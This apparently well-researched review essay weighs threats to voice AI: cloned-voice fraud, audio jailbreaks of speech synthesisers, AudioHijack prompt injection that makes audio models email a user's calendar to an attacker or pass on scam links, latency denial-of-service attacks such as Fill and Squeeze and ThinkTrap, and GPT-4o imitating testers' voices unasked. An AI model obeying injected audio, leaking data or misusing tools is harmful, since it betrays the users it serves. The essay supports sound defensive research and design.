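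Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk today is cheap automation, since AI callers were about as persuasive as people. They estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 per hour, while an agent built on Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs would make $1 to $3. Building the agent would cost $16,120 (260 hours at $62 per hour). One agent calling nonstop would earn that back in 226 to 655 days, and a hundred agents would take two to seven days, if there were enough people to call and phone companies didn't block the calls.

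US wages are a poor comparison for much of this crime. The FBI says Southeast Asian gangs run many cryptocurrency investment scams with forced labour, and their costs are presumably far lower. But criminals may not have to build an agent themselves. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes Balonx, a phishing kit that Group-IB investigated. Its calling module combines a language model and speech recognition from OpenAI with a voice from ElevenLabs, and poses to victims as "Carolina", an invented bank employee.

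Carolina doesn't imitate anyone, so requiring cloning services to get the speaker's consent wouldn't stop her, and neither would a tool that protects people's recordings from being cloned. Balonx relies on commercial models that answer quickly and sound natural, as their developers intended. KnowBe4 says the kit can fully automate these calls, but that doesn't show how many people it has deceived.

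### Harmful words from commercial systems

Speech synthesis can also cause harm through what it is made to say. It lets people produce recordings of abuse or incitement in bulk while hiding their identity. Conventional synthesisers read whatever text they receive. Newer commercial ones often use a large model that can refuse a request, and some providers also filter inputs and outputs.

In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these safeguards hold in five commercial systems, using three sets of harmful text in two languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio normally refused more than 80% of the sentences in one collection of hate speech. In one test, all five systems at first refused most of the hate-speech prompts, but spoke every one of them with at least one of the group's methods for bypassing refusals.

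The 100% figure is the attacker's best result, and an attacker without the group's expertise might do worse. The group also found that a provider could catch 57 to 93% of the attacks by checking the text that the model produces alongside its speech. Still, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The experiments show what the systems can be made to say, but they don't measure whether the recordings would persuade or hurt anyone. Someone who wanted only the recording could also run an open-source synthesiser with no safeguards.

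### The law on cloned voices in calls

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Companies therefore generally need a person's consent before using one in a call, as they do for recorded messages. A month earlier, New Hampshire voters had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary election. The commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from.

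The ruling clearly covers an automated caller like Carolina. It is less clear whether a person's live speech becomes "artificial" when a converter changes it. The distinction hardly matters for fraud, which is already a crime whatever voice the caller uses. The consent rule mainly affects legitimate businesses, though it also lets regulators act against illegal mass calls without proving that anyone lost money.

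The EU's AI Act requires certain synthetic audio to be labelled. JUMPSEC says this is mostly a duty to disclose and does not in itself make misuse a crime. It says UK prosecutors can use the Fraud Act, the Computer Misuse Act and the Online Safety Act, though Parliament wrote none of them with live cloning in mind. Criminals will not label their calls, so JUMPSEC advises companies to stop treating a voice or face as proof of identity. An employee who receives an unusual request should call back on a known number or get a second person's approval. Unlike watermarks and detectors, these checks don't depend on how good the clone is.

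### What complaints leave out

Researchers who worry about availability can reply that loss figures count only the harm that people notice and report. Someone who loses $10,000 to a fake relative can file a complaint, but someone who hears a navigation instruction two seconds late will probably blame the traffic or the phone. The operator of an overloaded service may see only an unexplained rise in demand. The FBI has no category for either problem, so the absence of reported losses is very weak evidence about how often such failures occur, and even weaker evidence about a rare one that delays a fire alarm.

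Complaints to the FBI can miss most of the damage from lost availability, even for a crime as familiar and serious as ransomware, which locks an organisation out of its own computers. Victims reported ransomware losses of about $32 million in 2025, but the bureau warns that this doesn't normally include lost business, time or wages, which are the main costs when a service stops working.

But this reply shows only that latency attacks could be causing unseen harm, and fraud goes unreported too. The fraud researchers also argue that attackers have a stronger motive for fraud, because a successful scam pays the caller directly. Slowing down a speech service usually earns an attacker nothing unless they can extort the operator or gain from the delay itself, as in the example of the bank's fraud warning.

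## The view that voice agents are most exposed through what they hear

A fraudster with a cloned voice still has to persuade a person. If the victim has a voice agent that can send email or move money, the fraudster could try to deceive the agent instead. On this view, deceiving the agent is the greater danger, because a fraudster who can steer it with sound can use whatever permissions its owner has given it.

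The hidden commands of the 2010s could only trigger what a phone or smart speaker already did on request. Newer attacks target audio language models, which take in sound directly and reply in text, speech or both. Such a model processes a person's request and any recording that comes with it together, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only analyse. Its mistakes also have wider effects. When OpenAI launched GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, it told developers they could build voice apps that "take action in real time".

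### Who is attacking whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that someone else gives the model. For example, a user asks for a summary of a recorded meeting, and a sound in the recording makes the agent email the user's calendar to a stranger.

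Prompt injection matters more than jailbreaking for most deployed services. A jailbreaker gets the output they asked for, which they could often get from an open model without safeguards, and the operator can close their account. The victim of an injection has done nothing wrong and may never learn why the agent misbehaved. One altered podcast could affect everyone who asks an agent to summarise it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also helps less against injection, because a request such as sending an email is legitimate when it comes from the owner.

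The third party has a harder task, though, because they can't see or change what the user asks, and the user may be listening to the recording.

The distinction is less clear on a phone line. A caller who pretends to be a bank's customer is the agent's user, but the real customer loses the money.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the third-party case. In AudioHijack, the attack it describes, someone alters a recording before it reaches the assistant. The attacker has the weights of the target model or a closely related one but doesn't know what the user will ask. The recording might be an online video, the attacker's own speech in a meeting, or a file that an agent downloads by itself.

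The altered recording makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker chose, such as announcing that it will send an email. The model then tends to continue as if its user had asked for that action. The group prepared each recording using 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 others.

The attacks targeted 13 openly available models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Five of the target behaviours needed no tools: claiming to hear nothing, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, passing on a scam link and adopting a persona. Three commercial language models judged whether each answer showed the intended behaviour. The average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the behaviour.

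SpeechGPT largely resisted the attacks, which succeeded 15 to 42% of the time. It converts all sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 symbols, which the group thinks leaves an attacker little room. Two models with more than 16,000 symbols lacked this protection. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off more generally: converting sound into symbols may discard cues that matter for safety, while keeping the full detail gives attackers more to work with.

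Three of the 13 models could use tools. The group gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email, and counted an attack as successful only if the right tool ran with the right details. Attacks that triggered a web search succeeded in 91 to 100% of trials, and those that triggered a download succeeded in 78 to 100%. The most damaging attack made the model read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker, which succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's opening words in 89% of these trials, but it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

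The group then sent recordings that had worked on their own computers to three commercial models, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral. The table gives the success rates.

| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
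| Passes on a scam link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Using only recordings that had already worked is fair, since a real attacker could do the same. But the first two models are hosted versions of models with public weights, so the attacker could practise on very similar models. Voxtral Small shares only its audio encoder with the model used for practice, and the attack was weaker there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recordings do not transfer well between model families. The results are therefore weak evidence about private models such as those behind ChatGPT's voice mode. With 50 recordings for each behaviour, figures near 50% also have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

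The group calls these systems voice agents, but it supplied the tools itself and uploaded the recordings as files. It did not attack a company's phone line or play the recordings aloud in a room.

AudioHijack disguises its changes to a recording as room echo. The claim that these changes are imperceptible rests on calculations, with no listening test. The distortion measurements compare each altered recording with a version of the original that has ordinary echo added, so they leave out the echo itself, which a listener might well hear. But echo is common in recorded meetings, and someone who had never heard the original would have little reason to be suspicious.

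A long recording gives some protection, because the rest of the audio dilutes the effect of the altered part. In a test on Gemma-3n, the smallest model, the attack tried to make it respond that the audio was empty. With 15 seconds altered, the success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised it to 89%.

### Looking for the hidden instruction

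Chen and colleagues found no defence made for this attack, so they adapted several from work on text and speech recognition.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model in its prompt and show it an example | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours |
| Ask the model whether its answer fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of harmless cases |
| Hide parts of the recording and see how much the output changes | At best, missed 21% of attacks and flagged 21% of harmless cases |
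| Distort the recording, for instance by filtering it, and compare outputs | Little better than chance |
| Measure how much weight the model gives the recording compared with the request | Caught 93% of attacks, or 69% when the attacker adapted |

The last method looks promising, since 98% of its alarms were correct before the attacker adapted. But real attacks are probably rare, so most recordings a service checks would be harmless. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and harmless recordings, the 98% figure implies that the detector flags about 1.9% of harmless ones, or about 190 false alarms a day for a service that processes 10,000 harmless recordings daily. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't have when they rent a model through an online service. An attacker who knew about the detector could avoid nearly a third of detections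 while lowering the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

In a chained agent, the hidden instruction would have to appear in the transcript, where a filter could catch it.

### What filters cost in refusals and delay

Research on jailbreaks gives a better idea of the drawbacks of defences. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by what they change: the words, their delivery, the sound wave or the model's internal representation of the sound. They tested the first three kinds on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in synthetic speech.

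They also tested two defences. VoiceShield is a separate program, or guard, that screens audio before it reaches the model. The other is a cautionary instruction in the model's prompt. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the last row shows the defences' downside for ordinary users.

| Request | No defence | VoiceShield | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
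| Plain harmful request | 7% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken jailbreak prompt | 18% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Request framed as fiction or role-play | 38% | 16% | 10% |
| Request surrounded by harmless material | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| Best of 20 ways of speaking | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Best of 20 audio edits | 22% | 19% | 2% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17% | 31% | 46% |

VoiceShield works well against openly harmful words but hardly helps when the attacker varies the accent, emotion or speaking rate. The cautionary prompt blocks far more attacks, but it also makes the service refuse nearly half of harmless requests, which would make it useless to most customers. The "best of 20" attacks succeeded partly because they had 20 attempts and needed only one harmful answer. They also took about a minute or more per request, compared with 12 seconds for the fictional framing.

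VoiceShield added little delay, taking 0.136 seconds per request on the group's hardware. If a service ran it before GPT-Realtime-2 at the lowest reasoning effort, the wait for the first sound would rise from 1.12 to about 1.26 seconds. Running the guard and the model at the same time might hide even that increase. For requests that every model rejected, the guard reduced the average total time from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds, because blocked requests never reached the model. So for this kind of filter, mistaken refusals are a bigger problem than delay.

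In *Acoustic Interference*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about why a voice can matter apart from its words. They gave the Qwen2.5-Omni model harmful typed requests together with harmless spoken sentences in many synthetic styles. The speech made the model more likely to comply with requests that usually failed, but less likely to comply with those that usually worked. A filter that read only the spoken words would find nothing wrong, but one that read the typed request could still catch the attack.

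Luo and colleagues conclude that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences. That imbalance fits the results above, though the number of published attacks is weak evidence of how often anyone uses them. Feng and colleagues did not test commercial services, which may have extra safeguards.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-Live

A voice model can also respond to what it hears in ways nobody intended. In 2024, GPT-4o, which produces speech directly, occasionally began to imitate the testers at OpenAI who were speaking with it. The news site The Decoder describes a clip in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's.

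GPT-4o may have imitated the tester's voice because it is autoregressive and was continuing a conversation that already contained that voice. The voice could have served as a reference clip, as in voice cloning. Nobody had asked for the imitation, so a check for suspicious requests would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two safeguards. The company trained the model to use a few preset voices made with voice actors. It also added an output classifier, a separate program that compares the speech, as the model generates it, with the chosen preset voice. If they don't match, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends.

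In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages. A much larger share of its alarms could be false in everyday use, because the model rarely imitates anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

OpenAI also ran its existing text filter on transcripts of both sides of the conversation. The filter can catch forbidden words but not a change of voice, so the company used a separate classifier for that. Testers saw some signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety training, but OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no figures.

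By July 2026, OpenAI had launched GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers found that the model followed OpenAI's rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default. The result is more reassuring because they tested the model without the released version's extra safeguards, though the card doesn't give the number of attempts.

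Those safeguards check what the user says and what the model generates throughout the call. They can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or end the call. OpenAI's new tests mostly cover forbidden or sensitive content in conversations with users. Its testers also tried altered audio, but the card gives no separate results for those attempts, so it is hard to tell how GPT-Live would respond to an attack like AudioHijack.

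GPT-Live has few tools of its own and can't run code, and OpenAI says it will reconsider its cybersecurity safeguards before adding more tools. GPT-Live passes more complex work to other OpenAI models, which apply their own safeguards. This arrangement should help with requests that are harmful in themselves, but it may help less with an instruction to email a calendar, which could look just as ordinary to the next model. Interrupting a reply can stop a harmful sentence partway through, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

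### What a hijacked bank agent could still do

Critics of this view can reply that a service doesn't need a model that always interprets audio correctly, because it can limit what the agent can do when the model acts on the wrong sound. Permissions determine which actions the agent can take, and confirmation steps require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it.

A bank's phone agent might be able to read out balances, freeze cards and pay up to £200 a day to people the customer has paid before. A hostile sound in a video playing near the customer, if it still worked after passing through the phone line, could make the agent try to send £5,000 to a new account. If the bank's payment system enforces the limits, it would reject the payment. A limit that exists only in the agent's prompt is much weaker, because it relies on the hijacked model to obey it. The sound could still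 make the agent freeze a card or pay the customer's landlord £200, but most attackers would gain nothing from either.

Customers sometimes need to pay someone new, so the bank might allow such payments if the customer confirms them. Voxtral-Mini tended to ask before it sent an email, which suggests that confirmation helps. The calendar attack succeeded against it 59% of the time, compared with 89 to 96% for attacks that used its other tools. But a hijacked model might skip the question, or describe a different payment to the customer from the one it is making.

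A safer design keeps the model out of payment confirmation. The payment system sends the payee's name and the amount to the bank's app, where the customer approves or rejects the payment. The agent neither writes the message nor interprets the answer. If 95% of hijacking attempts led to a payment request, and one customer in 20 approved the request without reading it, fewer than 5% of attempts would succeed. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an independent check can stop most attacks even when the model is easy to fool.

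The check takes a few seconds and requires the customer to have the app. If the bank also asked for approval before every balance enquiry, customers might start approving everything out of habit, so it should save the check for new payees and large sums. Customers without a smartphone could approve using their phone's keypad. That would be less secure on a line that carries key presses as audible tones, because a hostile sound could contain the same tones.

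Approval in the app would also stop many impostors who call the bank in a cloned voice, because the request goes to the real customer's phone. It wouldn't stop a scammer who had already persuaded the customer to approve the payment.

Permissions need to cover combinations of actions too. Reading a calendar and sending an email are ordinary tasks, but together they let AudioHijack leak private information. A bank agent that can open statements and send email has the same weakness. The bank can fix it by letting the agent email statements only to the customer's registered address.

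Limiting what the agent says is much harder. A hijacked agent could tell the customer to call a number because criminals are emptying the account. Speaking requires no special permission, and the customer has good reason to trust a voice on the bank's line. The bank could check each reply for phone numbers and links that aren't on an approved list. But a false statement with neither, such as "your payment has gone through", would pass. To catch it, the bank would have to compare it with the account records before the customer heard it.

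Confirmation also works only if someone is there to give it. Some agents collect and process recordings while their owner is away. Such an agent can save sensitive actions for later approval, but this makes it less convenient. If it acts immediately, only permissions remain of these two limits.

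## Would a latency attack disrupt a deployed service?

A hijacked agent can do harm with one short action, but security and engineering views differ on whether an attack that only makes speech longer can do harm. Both sides accept that researchers have made models on their own machines talk for too long. Gao and colleagues conclude that banks, alarms and cars are at risk. An engineer could reply that an attacker may not be able to get the input into those systems, that compression may destroy it on the way, and that the extra speech may delay only the attacker. The papers on these attacks report laboratory tests, so any claim about a deployed service is an inference from them.

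### Who can reach the weights, the text or the voice

TTSlow and the noise attack on speech language models both require the target model's weights, so they can work against a private model only if an attack made on another model transfers to it. Cheng and colleagues tested transfer with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The noise pushed the answer to the length limit in 81 to 87% of cases on the model it was made for, but in only 7 to 13% of cases on another.

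That is a low rate for a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. Someone who tries 100 altered recordings on a private service might find about ten that work, recognise them by the length of the answers, and send them repeatedly. This assumes that the service resembles the tested models as closely as they resemble one another, which may not be true of a much larger commercial model.

If a company runs a public model unchanged, the attack doesn't need to transfer from another model, because anyone can download the same weights. The attacker can prepare recordings on their own computer, leaving no trace in the company's logs, and expect a result close to the higher figure. They still have to work out which model the company uses.

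Many companies fine-tune a public model on their own data before deploying it, which may stop an attack developed on the public model from working. The best evidence comes from text models. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for short prompts that make a language model write at great length. They developed prompts on a Llama model that had been fine-tuned on output from DeepSeek's R1, then tried them on other models. Other Llama models wrote fewer than 800 tokens, while models from a different family that shared the DeepSeek training data often wrote more than 4,096. Shared fine-tuning data therefore mattered more than shared architecture, so a company that trains on its own recordings may get some protection by accident.

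TTSlow also requires control over the text or the speaker embedding. A bank or alarm company chooses the voice itself, so an outsider would have to break into the server to alter the embedding. Someone with that access could shut down the service instead.

Attackers can reach the text more easily, but they can usually control only part of it. A fraudster might choose the merchant's name in a bank's spoken warning, whereas TTSlow searches the whole sentence for the most damaging characters. The fraudster could learn the bank's wording by triggering a warning on their own account, then search for a name that makes the whole sentence run on. Gao's group did not test changes confined to a few words. If the payment network accepts only plain Latin letters, look-alike characters would never reach the speech system.

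An attacker could also target a car that reads text messages aloud, since anyone with the driver's number can send one. A message that took too long to read out could delay a direction to turn left, but only if the same synthesiser handles both and the car doesn't give directions priority, which is easy to fix.

Outsiders have the most control over the input at a voice-cloning service, where customers supply both the text and the voice. But a customer who sends a hostile request also receives the overlong recording.

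### What compression removes

Noise aimed at a speech language model also has to survive transmission. Phone calls and voice messages pass through a codec, a program that compresses sound by discarding detail people are unlikely to miss. A codec may well remove the noise that Cheng's group added, which was limited to a ten-thousandth of full volume. That is only about three of the steps in which ordinary 16-bit audio stores loudness. The steps in G.711, a common telephone codec, are larger than this limit even for the quietest sounds.

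Cheng and colleagues found that MP3 compression weakened their attack, though they show the result only as a graph. Adding random noise about as strong as the attack's own noise also made the attack unreliable. They warn that an attacker could allow for compression when preparing the recording.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* to force a model to output a chosen phrase, such as confirmation of a bank transfer, rather than to make its answers longer. Their attack succeeds only if the phrase appears word for word.

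Their method uses EnCodec, a neural codec that turns sound into lists of numbers and back, and changes those numbers instead of the sound wave. The resulting noise lies mostly at low frequencies, where codecs keep the most detail. 88% of its energy is below 4 kHz, compared with 70% when the program changes the wave directly. During the search, the program also compresses the sound at a random quality setting with Opus, a codec used for internet calls. Opus gives no usable slope for the optimisation, so the program calculates the slope as though Opus had left the sound unchanged.

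The table shows success rates on Qwen2-Audio for 50 recordings of routine banking requests. The researchers trained both versions against Opus in the same way and made the noise equally strong in each.

| Compression, 64 to 192 kilobits per second | Changes made through EnCodec | Changes made to the sound wave |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80–88% | 22–26% |
| MP3 | 74–90% | 22–24% |
| AAC | 2% | 0% |

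The MP3 result is impressive because the program was not trained on MP3. AAC, another common codec, stopped the attack on this model, but the same kind of attack on Qwen2.5-Omni still succeeded 54 to 66% of the time after AAC. A third model, Audio Flamingo 3, was about as vulnerable as the others to short phrases but harder to control with long ones. With Opus at moderate quality, the success rate averaged 85.5% across the three models and all the scenarios. It fell to 36% for banking requests on Qwen2.5-Omni at the lowest quality, 16 kilobits per second.

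It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a latency attack. Suppressing a stop signal should be easier because it doesn't require exact words. But the effect has to last for hundreds of tokens, and the forced phrases worked reliably only up to about 20 words. An attacker might combine the two attacks by forcing the model to begin by saying it will recite a very long list.

The noise was also loud, with about a quarter of the power of the original recording. That would matter to an attacker hiding it in a podcast, but much less to one phoning a voice agent, because no person is listening. Compression is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who has the model's weights. An attacker without them would still have difficulty, since Roh and colleagues had to prepare new recordings for each model.

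### Long speech that starts on time

Suppose the hostile input arrives intact and the model talks for four times as long as it should. Whether anyone waits longer depends on how the service delivers the speech. *VoxServe* (2026), which describes a system for serving speech language models, sets out two conditions for good streaming: a short time to first audio, and the arrival of each later chunk before the listener has heard everything sent so far. If chunk *i* arrives at time *t*_*i* and plays for *C*_*i* seconds, the second condition is

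*t*_*i* ≤ *t*_1 + *C*_1 + *C*_2 + … + *C*_(*i*−1)

A longer answer only adds chunks at the end, so it breaks neither condition as long as the server keeps generating speech faster than it plays.

SpeechT5 still generated speech much faster than the speech would play under TTSlow's strongest attack. It appears to have kept up with playback under the text attack too, since the graph of computing times for that attack ends at 10 seconds and the speech averaged 11.9 seconds.

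Streaming doesn't help if the service finishes the whole recording before playing it, or if the model reasons at length before generating speech. A warning may also have to wait for an earlier announcement to finish.

The two conditions also don't guarantee that the listener hears anything useful. A chunk of silence, such as Cheng's attack produced, can arrive on time, so an operator who tracked only delivery times would notice no problem while the listener heard nothing. The operator would have to measure the time to the first word to catch this.

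For a latency attack to hurt strangers on a large scale, it has to use up something they share.

### An invented server with 20 slots

This example uses made-up numbers to show when sharing becomes a problem. A server has 20 slots, each handling one request at a time. Twelve requests arrive each second, and each normally takes one second, so on average 12 slots are busy and 8 are free.

If a fraction *q* of the requests takes *k* times as long, the average number of slots needed is

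12 × (1 + *q*(*k* − 1))

The server is full when this reaches 20, which happens when *q* = 0.67 ÷ (*k* − 1). If hostile requests take four times as long as normal ones, they fill the server when they make up 22% of the total. If they take eight times as long, 9.5% is enough. If an output cap limits every request to twice the normal length, the attacker needs 67%.

An attacker would more likely add requests to the genuine ones than replace them, and many services limit how often each account can send requests. The next table assumes 12 genuine requests per second and a limit of ten requests per minute for each account.

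| Time each hostile request takes | Extra requests per second that fill the server | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s (an ordinary flood) | 8 | 48 |
| 2 s (with the cap) | 4 | 24 |
| 4 s | 2 | 12 |
| 8 s | 1 | 6 |

The latency attack takes less work than an ordinary flood by a factor of *k*. That helps the attacker, but someone who can open 12 accounts can perhaps open 48. The cap removes much of the attack's advantage, but the threat remains.

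Other customers would hardly notice the attack while the server had free slots. Once demand exceeds capacity, the queue grows for as long as the attack continues. If 30% of the 12 requests took four times as long, they would need 22.8 slots in total, but the server has only 20. After a minute at full capacity, a new customer would wait about eight seconds before the server started on their request, and streaming can't shorten that wait. An operator who automatically rents more servers could avoid the queue, but would be paying for about two-thirds more capacity than normal by the time the original server would have filled up.

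### How real serving software behaves

The example treats slots as independent, which is roughly how modern serving software works. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested latency attacks on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They ran the text model Qwen3-8B on one graphics card with room for 16 requests at a time, and made 50 to 75% of the requests hostile. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token.

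The reason is continuous batching. Older software processed requests in groups and waited for the longest to finish before starting the next group, so one endless answer held up everyone in it. With continuous batching, the scheduler checks after every token and gives any free slot to the next request. An endless answer then occupies one slot while short requests pass through the others. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the average extra wait that one hostile request causes:

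extra wait ≤ time to read the hostile prompt ÷ number of slots

This formula doesn't include the length of the answer. But the limit holds only while the server has free memory and is not almost full. For the invented server, the limit would apply up to 95% of capacity.

Memory can run out before the slots do. The KV cache stores intermediate results for every token a language model has read or written, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. This cache grows as the answer gets longer. Leaving aside the prompt, an answer four times the normal length ends up with about four times the cache and holds it for four times as long, so its total memory use over time is about 16 times normal. A cap at twice the normal length reduces this to about four times.

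The group built an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that exploits this weakness. The attacker first sends requests with very long answers until the cache is nearly full. New requests then have to wait, and because vLLM takes them in order, one large request at the front blocks small ones behind it. The attacker next sends shorter requests that push the server just over its limit. vLLM then evicts a running request and later has to rebuild that request's cache. The attacker can't see the server's memory use but can estimate it, because every user's tokens arrive more slowly as the cache fills.

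The table shows the average wait for the first token in the group's main experiments. The researchers first sent two existing latency attacks, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, at fixed intervals.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 3.46 s | 1.07 s |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 10.55 s | 13.29 s |
| Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text | 11.05 s | 97.83 s | 5.31 s |
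| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 104.50 s | 16.08 s |

The group calculated that, with ordinary text prompts, Fill and Squeeze made users of the first two models wait about 75 and 742 times as long, respectively. At typical token prices, each Fill and Squeeze attack in the table would have cost less than a dollar.

These results support a narrower claim than that of Wang's group, which presents older latency attacks as largely ineffective. LoopLLM hardly affected other users in the first experiment, but here it raised the average wait on Qwen3-8B twelvefold, and the slowest 1% of requests waited about a minute or more. The server evicted running requests 1,104 times during that test, so its memory had clearly run out. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone caused longer waits than Fill and Squeeze with ordinary text. The effect on other users depended on how much memory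 the server had free, and an attacker doesn't always need a clever schedule to exhaust that memory.

These were text models, but a speech language model generates audio tokens in the same way, according to *VoxServe*, so its cache should fill similarly, though it is hard to say how quickly. In Cheng's tests, the noise raised peak memory on the smallest model by 1.9 GB. If each attacked request needed that much extra, about 20 at once would fill the group's 48 GB card, but some of the increase may be temporary working space that requests could share. The vLLM results are a weaker guide to a conventional synthesiser such as SpeechT5, which is much smaller and may run on quite different software.

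### Cheaper ways to keep a server busy

An attacker can overload a server without perturbing audio. ThinkTrap searches for prompts that make a model give long answers, and it doesn't need access to the model's weights. It starts with a list of 20 numbers and expands it into a 20-token prompt with a fixed random formula. It then sends the prompt to the target, counts the tokens in the answer, and adjusts the numbers in whatever direction has produced longer answers. In the researchers' examples, which included commercial models from Google and OpenAI, finding a prompt that drew out more than 4,000 tokens cost about 2 to 44 cents.

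Li and colleagues report that five to ten such prompts a minute could cut a server's output to as little as 1% of normal and make users wait up to 100 times as long for the first token. They tested this on their own servers, and sent commercial services only enough queries to measure answer length.

In the experiment they describe in most detail, an 8-billion-parameter model ran on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are consumer graphics cards from 2018, and could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Each hostile prompt caused about four minutes of computing. At ten prompts a minute, around 40 unfinished answers would be sharing the cards at any time. After about 80 prompts, the memory ran out and requests began to fail.

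This server was easy to overload. It slowed down markedly even when the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, and stayed stable only with a limit of 128. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to 43 tokens per second, while Wang's single card was producing more than 200 per second if all 16 of its slots were in use. Li's group used a general-purpose library for this test, and a program built for serving many users would probably have performed better.

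The service also collapsed when the group attacked a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B processors, each with 64 GB of memory, so a weak server can't be the whole explanation. A detector for repetitive text only postponed the collapse, because the long answers varied too much for it to recognise them. A scheduler that made each request rejoin the queue after 1,024 tokens kept the service running, but slowed responses for legitimate users who needed long answers. The researchers warn that many attackers at once could still congest the service.

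Prompts like these are difficult to use against a voice agent. ThinkTrap picks tokens for their effect, so the resulting prompt may not be a sentence anyone could say. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* that misspellings and nonsense are hard to deliver through speech recognition. They studied a different attack, in which the attacker plants examples in a model's training data that teach it not to stop generating.

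Ordinary requests don't have this problem. In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that perturbations are often unnecessary, because a harmless-looking instruction to do something impractical can make a language model write far too much. They used several AI agents to expand a set of human-written examples into a larger collection of such requests. These caused excessive output in both commercial and open models, and existing defences had significant weaknesses. The names Yiming Chen and Xianghu Yue appear on both this paper and TTSlow, so the shift away from perturbations may have come partly from people who had worked on them.

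A caller can speak this kind of request. One of Wang's prompts asks for a story with a 50-word grammatical analysis after every sentence, and nothing in it would confuse a speech recogniser or be lost in compression. A hospital receptionist agent could reasonably refuse it, but a general assistant might not. A caller can also tie up an agent without any technical skill by staying on the line and asking questions.

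This comparison gives operators more reason to protect availability, even though it weakens the case that perturbations are a practical threat to it. An operator who blocked every altered recording would still face callers who make excessive requests. Limiting answer length, requests per customer and each customer's share of memory helps against both.

### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers could answer much of this with one experiment on a speech service that resembles a commercial one. The service would stream audio, use continuous batching, cap output length and limit each account's usage. Simulated customers would hold ordinary conversations while attackers sent hostile requests through a real phone codec, starting at 1% of traffic and increasing from there. Some attackers would have the model's weights, some would use attacks developed on another model, and some would simply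 ask for long answers.

The important measurement is how long genuine customers wait for the first intelligible word, including the 1% who wait longest. The researchers should also count stalled sentences and dropped calls, repeat the tests without the cap, and record what the attack costs. Most importantly, they should compare the attack with an equal number of normal requests, because any server fails if it gets enough requests.

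If the attack harmed genuine customers only when an ordinary flood of requests of similar size would also have harmed them, the engineering view would be right about availability. If a few accounts could add several seconds to other customers' calls despite the cap and the limits, Gao's group would be right that slow speech is a security problem, even if the attackers had caused it simply by asking the model.

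## Do safeguards against voice cloning survive an attacker who knows them?

That experiment would reveal little about voice cloning, because the harm comes from a system that works properly. Three technical safeguards are meant to prevent this harm. Speakers can alter their recordings before publishing them, so that cloning programs copy the voice badly. Companies that sell synthetic speech can hide a mark in it, and banks or phone companies can run detectors on calls. If these safeguards work against someone who knows how they operate, the remaining problem is getting people to use them. If they fail, wider use would stop only careless attackers, and researchers would have to find better safeguards.

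In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) call existing countermeasures largely reactive and say that attackers can adapt to get past them. That is fair for detectors, but results for altered recordings are more mixed.

### Recordings that teach a model nothing

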